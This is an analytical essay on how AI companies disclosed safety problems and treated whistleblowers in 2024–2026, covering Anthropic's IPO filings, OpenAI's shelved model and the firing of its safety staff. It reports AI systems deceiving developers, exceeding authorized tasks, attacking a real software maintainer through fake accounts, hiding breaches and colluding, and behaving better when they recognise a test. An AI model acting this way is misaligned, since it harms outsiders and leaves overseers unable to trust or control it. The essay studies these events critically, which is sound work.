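Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", roughly meaning that AI has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Three days later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers believed help from AI explained much of the acceleration.

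On November 10, Anthropic said in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a system card dated November 9, it had said that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have been more reassured than someone who read the filing.

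Anthropic may have corrected the filing so quickly because of securities law, although METR's report or the company's own timetable could also explain the speed. Investors may not have seen the change as bad news. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. On that reading, reaching a threshold written to trigger extra safety rules would also be evidence that the plan was working.

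The shares began trading on November 19 at 34 percent above the offer price, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The rise does not show that investors ignored the warnings. The offer price could already reflect them, since most had been public for more than three weeks, and new shares often rise on their first day.

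### What the companies disclosed in 2026

On June 4 Anthropic published a paper on AI's role in building AI. *When AI Builds Itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code being added to the company's systems, and recommended that the world keep the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. That month the company also said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, followed by two related models, Sol and Luna.

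These announcements did the companies little harm. Anthropic's report on misuse described other people's wrongdoing and the company's success in stopping it. *When AI Builds Itself* discussed a danger the whole industry shared, and it also showed customers and investors how capable Claude had become. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic published that piece the same week it submitted its draft IPO filing. The commentary rejects the charge of hypocrisy, because one of Anthropic's safety positions had done the company real harm that spring.

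OpenAI gave up more by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

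Under OpenAI's voluntary safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject its advice, a formal power much like the one Thiokol's managers used in 1986. In this case, OpenAI's leaders held the product back. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

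But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that people had expected the model to improve most at working without human help. A model that deceives its supervisors and exceeds its instructions is especially hard to sell for that purpose, because customers would not plan to check its work. The delay was also short, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and an improved GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The decision shows that OpenAI will delay a model that could harm its customers, but it is weaker evidence that the company would delay one that works perfectly for customers and endangers everyone else.

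In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

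The institute replayed the scenario and described the results in its own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and those models might behave worse when they believe the situation is real.

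Anthropic could not have kept this incident secret, because a government institute had run the test and was publishing its own findings. Anthropic had to decide whether to add an explanation and how frank to be. It called the behavior severe dishonesty rather than a technical malfunction, which was franker and might have worried business customers. But the institute's report would have made a milder description look evasive.

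### Why do companies disclose safety problems?

At least four motives could lead a company to admit a fault or withhold a model, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Motive | What the company would tend to disclose | What would count against this motive |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere caution | Serious faults, even when nobody else knows and the admission is costly | It hides serious faults until someone else finds them |
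| Fear of leaks | Faults that many employees or outsiders already know about | It volunteers faults that only a few trusted people knew about |
| Legal duty | Whatever the law requires, and little more | It discloses much that no law requires |
| Marketing | Dangers that make the product sound powerful | It admits faults that make the product sound unreliable |

Marketing is easiest to suspect in the case of Claude Mythos. When Anthropic announced the model, it declined to release it to the public because the model had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Saying a product is too powerful to sell impresses people as well as frightening them, and *AI, at a Crossroads* records that some observers thought the announcement overhyped. In 2019, OpenAI had similarly called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages over the year.

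OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing, since few people want to buy a program that lies to them, though OpenAI might still hope to benefit from looking strict. It may also have feared leaks, because the Wall Street Journal was reporting on the decision when OpenAI confirmed it, and a canceled launch is difficult to hide when many employees have worked toward it. The timing would be better evidence of OpenAI's motives if the company had announced the problem well before any journalist asked.

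The companies probably publish some documents because the law requires them to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company will meet new requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework goes further than the law in some situations and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. If OpenAI kept publishing bad results that only its voluntary rules covered, even when doing so hurt sales, legal duty would be a poor explanation for those disclosures. But a company can change its voluntary rules whenever it likes.

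Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* traces a binding safety commitment that Anthropic adopted when it was valued at $4 billion. The commitment was still in force in September 2025, at a valuation of $183 billion, but Anthropic had dropped it by the time its valuation reached $380 billion. The article does not claim that the higher valuation caused the change. The dates are consistent with growing commercial pressure, but also with an honest judgment that the commitment no longer made sense while rivals kept going.

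On the other hand, Anthropic accepted losses in its dispute with the Pentagon, so marketing and legal duty cannot explain everything it does for safety. But that dispute was about how customers may use Claude. A company can hold firm on this, which makes it look principled, and still be reluctant to publish its own faults because doing so makes it look careless.

The motives can also work together. An executive may sincerely want to delay a faulty model and find it easier to persuade colleagues because the story could leak. The best way to tell the motives apart would be to compare the faults a company knew about, including those that never became news, with what it published, but this requires access to the company's internal records.

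### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

METR had some of that access when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low. In its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

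Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR believed that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who relied on the published report would therefore have overrated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

As in Dye's model of disclosure, readers of the public report could not tell whether Anthropic's silence concealed bad news. The company may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since details about weak monitoring could reveal confidential work or help someone evade the monitoring. But withholding them leaves the public with a less accurate picture whatever the reason, and a company with worse motives could use the same reasons as an excuse to leave out the same things.

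Anthropic deserves some credit, because METR needed the company's examples to make this criticism. Anthropic did not publish the examples itself, but it let outsiders see evidence that made it look worse, which is some evidence that it was not trying to suppress warnings. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring.

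METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low may not last. If a model is safe because its capabilities are weak, that protection shrinks as models become more capable, and METR found in its November report that Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. The low risk in July therefore offers little reassurance about later models unless the safeguards improve too.

Reviews like these also depend on the companies' cooperation. Donations fund METR, and it does not accept payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also relies on for its own research. For the November report, Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its employees. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could cooperate less the next time, and METR would have trouble telling whether the developer had more to hide or was just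 tired of criticism.

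## What did AI companies do when insiders made their concerns public?

METR could criticize Anthropic's monitoring because Anthropic had shown it the evidence. Employees can reveal a problem without their company's consent, though they may lose their jobs or shares. Several people at AI companies have taken that risk since 2024, and the companies' responses are nearly a direct test of whether embarrassment changes their conduct.

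Much of what the insiders alleged remains disputed. Some disclosed things their company had kept quiet, while others criticized plans it had announced. To compare the cases, we need to know what people inside the company knew, how the public found out, what the company lost and what it changed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, left in April 2024 without signing. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders report problems at AI companies, he put about $2 million at risk, or 85 percent of his family's net worth. AIWI also cites a post on the web forum LessWrong estimating that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life.

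The terms forbade signers to reveal that the agreement existed, so outsiders could learn nothing from former employees' silence. The news site Vox published the terms on May 17, 2024. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that this was "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". He said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers. The documents make his denial harder to believe but do not prove that he had read the clauses. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

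Embarrassment seems to have led OpenAI to drop the provision quickly, but conditions were favorable. The documents left little to dispute. The terms threatened every current employee who held equity, and OpenAI needed those employees to stay. If Altman was right that the company had never used the provision, it gave up almost nothing by dropping it. OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange, so researchers cannot use a share price to estimate what the episode cost the company.

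Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, made a broader complaint public on the same day. He said he had resigned because safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI disputed this. Leike was criticizing the company's priorities, which it could not correct by rewriting a contract. OpenAI dissolved his team, and in February 2026 it dissolved a second team that was supposed to keep the company to its mission.

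### The right-to-warn letter

*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) recounts that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter in June 2024. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism about risks, and to create a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and that many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal.

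The signatories alleged that employees would have trouble telling anyone about a fault their company had hidden, but they did not reveal a particular one. Kokotajlo gave a more specific example that August, when he told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

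In April 2024, before Vox's story and the letter, OpenAI had already opened an anonymous reporting line, one of the things the signatories wanted, so neither prompted it. In January 2026 the company published a revised policy on raising concerns. According to OpenAI (2026), the policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns, including about AI safety. It confirms their right to report to government agencies and names four, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general's office. Staff from OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some reports may reach a committee of the board.

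The policy still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. An employee who warned managers, got no answer and then gave a newspaper confidential test results could still face punishment. The letter had asked companies to protect people in roughly that position. Companies have good reasons to keep some secrets, since published details of a model could help competitors or criminals. But managers initially decide whether a disclosure reveals a trade secret, and the disclosure may embarrass them.

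The letter's contribution to this policy is unclear. OpenAI published the policy less than two weeks after California's law protecting AI whistleblowers took effect on January 1. The letter may have helped bring about that law, but AIWI describes the connection inconsistently. It credits Kokotajlo and the other signatories with significantly influencing the legislation in its summary of the cases, but calls the direct link unknown in its announcement of the same research.

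### Research on job losses

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research showing that AI could harm the economy. The report cited four people familiar with the matter, according to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*. At least two researchers had quit. One, Tom Cunningham, wrote on leaving that the economic research team felt a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff in a message that the company should talk about hard subjects but also build solutions to the problems it raised.

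AIWI says in its heading that OpenAI "suppressed" this research, which is a stronger claim than the allegations AIWI summarizes. The sources said the company had become "more guarded", and AIWI does not identify a finished study that managers blocked. A company may decline to publish a paper because the work is weak, because the paper would embarrass it, or for both reasons. Cunningham's message and the resignations show that some of the researchers thought embarrassment played a part.

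At least two economists left OpenAI and the company lost some credibility, but AIWI records no change in what OpenAI published afterward. Karpoff's distinction between counterparties and third parties may explain why. Workers whose jobs are at risk have the most reason to want the research, but their employers buy the software. An employer who hopes to save on wages has little reason to stop buying from OpenAI because it played down job losses.

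### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of several companies, communicated with one another without authorization and tried to hide what they had done. The most serious breach was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

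If that account is accurate, it resembles the Challenger launch more closely than any other case here, because managers put a schedule ahead of a specific internal safety warning and then the kind of accident the employees feared happened. But the account reached the public through several intermediaries. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman in which 20 Democratic members of Congress cited a New York Times story about the warnings. The executives' answer is summarized in only one line, which is too little to tell whether they had a good reason to think the monitoring was adequate. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August 31 reply to an earlier letter.

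OpenAI made large changes after the breach. It let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records, and it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On October 29, the day of the lawmakers' letter, it said that in a replay of the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. This suggests that better monitoring could have given people time to intervene, though it is easier to build an alarm for an incident whose details you already know. The changes do not show that OpenAI had started to listen to warnings, because by then the agents had broken into other companies, whose owners had to be told.

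Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had called for such a slowdown in an open letter in July.

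OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang, but the two sides disagree about nearly everything else. Korbak said managers told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for reading an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that Wang had needed access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They wrote that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

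OpenAI said all three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. People use disappearing messages to protect their privacy as well as to leak secrets, and nobody can now read these messages to find out which was the case. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

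Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage warnings. It has not published its specific reasons, so employees who talk to outside evaluators cannot tell which conduct to avoid. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that people at OpenAI were now afraid to do things that had been normal a month earlier. Thiokol's staff had drawn similar lessons from the treatment of Boisjoly and McDonald. The January policy does not resolve this uncertainty, because the rights it describes cover reports inside the company and to government agencies, not reports to METR.

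OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and would keep its promise to give outside evaluators access, but it did not reverse the dismissals. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep the pause on the most capable models until independent oversight exists.

### Coxon's resignation and Robinson's essay

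On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He said the companies were racing toward AI that improves itself, and that people who built it thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on safety. He had spent three years at the two companies, only a short part of it at Anthropic.

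Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he doubted safety work could withstand competitive pressure and thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful AI. He also accused executives of expressing fear in private while using milder words with the press. He did not reveal a suppressed test result. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Because Hubinger runs the work, his statement about the plan is stronger evidence than his estimate, which is a personal judgment that nobody can check.

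Anthropic's official response praised the company's safeguards, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo, whose *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) collects these replies, points out that the two men proposed different remedies. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. Amodei published an essay in favor of pacing, but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement changed nothing and required no sacrifice from Anthropic.

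That is too harsh if the companies keep their promises of outside access. Anthropic offered to let independent evaluators watch its work, and on September 12 Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But Coxon does not deserve all the credit, since the Hugging Face breach and the July open letter had already put pressure on both companies. Current employees also agreed with him under their own names, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic silences all criticism. But a company may find it easier to tolerate a general warning that its chief executive shares than a report that a particular product is unsafe.

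David Robinson's job made his departure from OpenAI more awkward for the company. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches, so he had helped explain its safety work to the public. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he called the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument that OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to adopt precautions like those of aviation and nuclear power.

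630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied to Robinson's essay by saying the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. He said OpenAI had paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, so Robinson's criticism cannot explain that decision. The pause partly answers his criticism, but it also fits his description of a company that adds safeguards after something has gone wrong.

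### Can critics shame a company over a policy it announced?

In February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. According to Voss, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company faced competitive pressure and needed flexibility to remain viable. Since nobody had to leak the change, the case shows what public criticism can do when there is no cover-up to expose.

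On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the dropped commitment. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers, along with people who want AI to advance faster. By November 24 the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026).

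Investors still bid up Anthropic's shares when trading began the day after the statement. But they had known about the policy change for nine months, so we can learn little from the rise about how much the broken commitment hurt Anthropic. Critics might still influence Anthropic through employees or legislators, who can take longer to act. In the first weeks after the statement, it was too early to tell whether Anthropic would restore the commitment.

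If critics punish every retreat from a voluntary commitment, they may also discourage other companies from making any, because a company that never promised to pause avoids the charge of hypocrisy that a more ambitious rival faces. On the other hand, promises help a company recruit staff and win customers who care about safety, and they would be worth little if the company could abandon them without criticism after receiving those benefits. Dropping the commitment openly was at least better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it, since outsiders could then decide how far to trust the company.

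### Did Meta pay $17 billion for burying research?

In August 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to a proposed settlement of up to $17 billion with 51 attorneys general. The settlement does not require Meta to admit wrongdoing. Voss describes the claims as concerning product design, because the attorneys general alleged that Meta had intentionally built the two platforms to encourage compulsive use by children and teenagers. On that description, the settlement was not a penalty for hiding internal research, though it could easily be cited as one.

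Internal research did play a part in the wider dispute. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed documents showing what Facebook's researchers knew about harm to users, and states that sued Meta in 2023 accused it of playing down such findings. But nobody can say how much of the $17 billion relates to concealment and how much to the design itself. Meta would also pay over ten years, at most $1.7 billion a year, which is about 1 percent of the $164.5 billion in revenue it reported for 2024.

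A leak about Meta's chatbots had a clearer result. In August 2025 Reuters published an internal document of about 200 pages that permitted the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was real, revised it, and later overhauled its rules for teenagers. It also faced a Senate investigation and a letter to AI companies from 44 attorneys general. Like OpenAI's exit agreements, the rules were written down, easy to understand and indefensible in public, and Meta could change them without withdrawing its chatbots.

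### AIWI's collection of 22 cases

AIWI's *Case Studies* describes 22 cases in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns. In six cases the insiders gave their names, and the other 16 reached the public through anonymous sources between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company. But it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and a company may attract scrutiny without changing anything.

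Some of the named insiders contributed to changes in products. Jack Poulson resigned from Google in 2018 over Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was secretly developing for China, and Google later abandoned it. Lukasz Krupski's reports to US regulators about Tesla contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. Shane Jones complained to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexualized pictures. Microsoft updated some safety features but left the product on the market, and Jones kept his job.

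Krupski fared much worse. According to AIWI, Tesla surveilled and sanctioned him after he reported safety concerns. He won two court cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remained unemployed. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. AIWI says Google pushed her out, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Three of the six named people later founded organizations concerned with AI accountability, so speaking up did not always end a career in the field.

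The anonymous cases led to fewer visible changes inside the companies. Only AIWI's entry on Meta's chatbot rules clearly describes a company changing the practice its insiders had complained about. Most of the others list investigations, political criticism or bad publicity. AIWI also sometimes implies a causal link that the dates make doubtful. For example, it notes that French police raided the offices of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, days after former employees told the Washington Post about its weak safety measures. But police rarely plan such a raid in a few days, so they were probably already preparing it.

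In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing anonymously told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days. They also said OpenAI had tested earlier versions of some models instead of the ones it released. An earlier set of tests had revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a test lasting days could have missed them. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. It released its o3 model on April 16, less than a week after the report.

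OpenAI also reportedly tried to identify leakers. Its security team is said to have given a special version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents, then fed it news stories to find out which employees could have known the leaked facts. Companies need some way to protect real secrets, and one anonymous source is weak evidence for how OpenAI used the tool. But employees who hear about it have to assume that they are more likely to be caught if they leak. The tool can therefore reduce p, the chance that outsiders learn about a suppressed warning, even if the company never uses it against a whistleblower.

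AIWI chose these cases from more than 70 and did not contact the companies. It did ask the named whistleblowers to review their own entries, so the accounts may favor them. Several of the anonymous cases have little to do with safety, such as delays in building data centers. OpenAI appears in seven and xAI in six, but more leaks from a company do not necessarily mean more misconduct. The company may have more employees willing to talk, or more reporters covering it.

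### Why the missing warnings matter

We hear about a suppressed warning only if managers ignored or hid it and someone then revealed it. The number of public cases is therefore roughly

public cases = W × s × x

where W is the number of serious warnings inside a company, s is the share that managers suppress, and x is the share of those that come out. Take two invented companies that each receive 100 warnings. One suppresses 10 of them and half of those come out. The other suppresses 50, but only a tenth come out. Each has five scandals, although the second company suppressed five times as many warnings.

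An increase in leaks can be a good or bad sign. AIWI found more anonymous cases in one year than named cases in nearly a decade. Managers may have suppressed more warnings that year, employees may have become more willing to talk, or warnings may have become more common as AI became more capable.

Public scandals, like the event studies, leave out the cases where fear of embarrassment worked. They also leave out faults that companies quietly fixed and warnings that managers successfully hid. They can show that fear of embarrassment sometimes fails to prevent suppression, but not how often.

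Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is nearly true of problems that stay inside a company, but less true when a model harms an outsider, who may notice and complain. The public might never have heard about the two warnings at OpenAI if its agents had not broken into Hugging Face. Reporters therefore probably learn more about warnings that came before a visible accident than about equally serious ones that happened not to be followed by one.

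### Did policies change more readily than releases?

The public record is a biased sample, but it contains responses that can be compared. The table uses "reported" or "alleged" for claims that the company disputes or that others have not established.

| Case | What people inside knew | How it came out | Known loss | What changed afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Leavers who refused to sign could lose equity | Kokotajlo refused; Vox published the terms | Staff trust | OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week |
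| Right-to-warn letter, 2024 | Alleged barriers to warning the public | Open letter | Bad publicity | OpenAI published a policy in 2026, perhaps because of a new law |
| OpenAI safety tests, 2025 | Reported cut from months to days | Anonymous sources | Bad publicity and political scrutiny | OpenAI released o3 within days |
| Meta chatbot rules, 2025 | Rules allowed "sensual" talk with children | Leaked document | Investigations | Meta revised the rules |
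| OpenAI job-loss research, 2025 | Alleged reluctance to publish | Anonymous sources | At least two researchers | No known change |
| Meta and compulsive use, 2026 | Alleged harmful design | Lawsuits and disclosed documents | Up to $17 billion, proposed | No admission of wrongdoing |
| Monitoring at OpenAI, 2026 | Two reported warnings | News reports after the breach | Scrutiny in Congress | Training pause and new monitors, after the breach |
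| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Private fears about the race | Posts on X | One researcher | Promises of outside access, partly for other reasons |
| Robinson's essay, 2026 | Alleged reliance on trial and error | Essay in The Atlantic | Lead author of safety reports | No known change |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | Nothing hidden | Anthropic's own announcement | Public criticism | No known reversal |

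OpenAI and Meta changed written terms and rules within weeks of outsiders reading them. Neither had to give up a product, and both could show critics a corrected document. Delaying a release, by contrast, costs revenue and may let a rival get ahead. In the earlier inequality, D > p × L, the cost of giving in (D) is close to zero for a contract clause but may be very large for a new model, so the same amount of embarrassment can be enough to change a clause but not to delay a model.

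Insiders who complain about a contract can also prove their case by publishing the document. Someone who warns that a model is unsafe usually has to persuade people of a risk, as Boisjoly did, and the company can answer that its own tests look fine. This difference could explain the pattern even if managers cared equally about both kinds of complaint.

There are exceptions. Google gave up Dragonfly before launching it, but Poulson was one of many employees who protested, and the company needed their labor. OpenAI shelved a model and paused training in 2026. Both decisions cost far more than rewriting a policy, but they came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies, and the shelved model had failed the company's own tests. None of the AI cases in the table clearly shows an insider's public warning alone making a company stop a release.

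The changes that are easier to make are also easier to reverse or work around. OpenAI's policy against retaliation was less than nine months old when it fired three safety researchers, and the company could say that it had fired them for something else and so had followed the policy.

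## Can law make suppressed warnings more likely to come out?

OpenAI wrote its own rule against retaliation and judged whether firing the three researchers had broken it. A law can let a court decide such disputes. It can also strengthen the reputational penalty for hiding a warning by protecting people who speak up, requiring companies to run tests and report incidents, and forcing the disclosure of evidence in lawsuits and official inquiries.

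Shapira (2014) argues in *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law* that corporate law works mainly by producing information. Directors who neglect their duties almost never pay damages out of their own pockets, so penalties alone can hardly deter them. But the legal process reveals how they behaved, and customers, investors and employees use that information to decide whom to deal with.

Raising the chance of exposure can discourage companies from hiding warnings more than a fine does. In the earlier invented example, speaking up cost a company $50 million and exposure cost $2 billion, so hiding a warning was cheaper on average if the chance of exposure was below 2.5 percent. A $1 million fine would barely change that threshold. But if the chance of exposure rose from 2 to 5 percent, the expected loss from hiding would rise from $40 million to $100 million, and speaking up would be cheaper.

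### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they did under the framework, including the results. A system card can serve this purpose.

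The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion in property. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

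Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

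The act's whistleblower provisions protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on each report. Every quarter, the developers must show the reports to officers and directors, except any who are accused in them.

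Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it and can recover legal fees. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. The company's burden matters because employers usually have another explanation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule on proof would probably not have helped her, because her concerns did not involve the kind of catastrophe the act defines.

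Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees about their rights. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments made fewer people eligible and weakened the safeguards. Staff outside the protected group can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that break no law.

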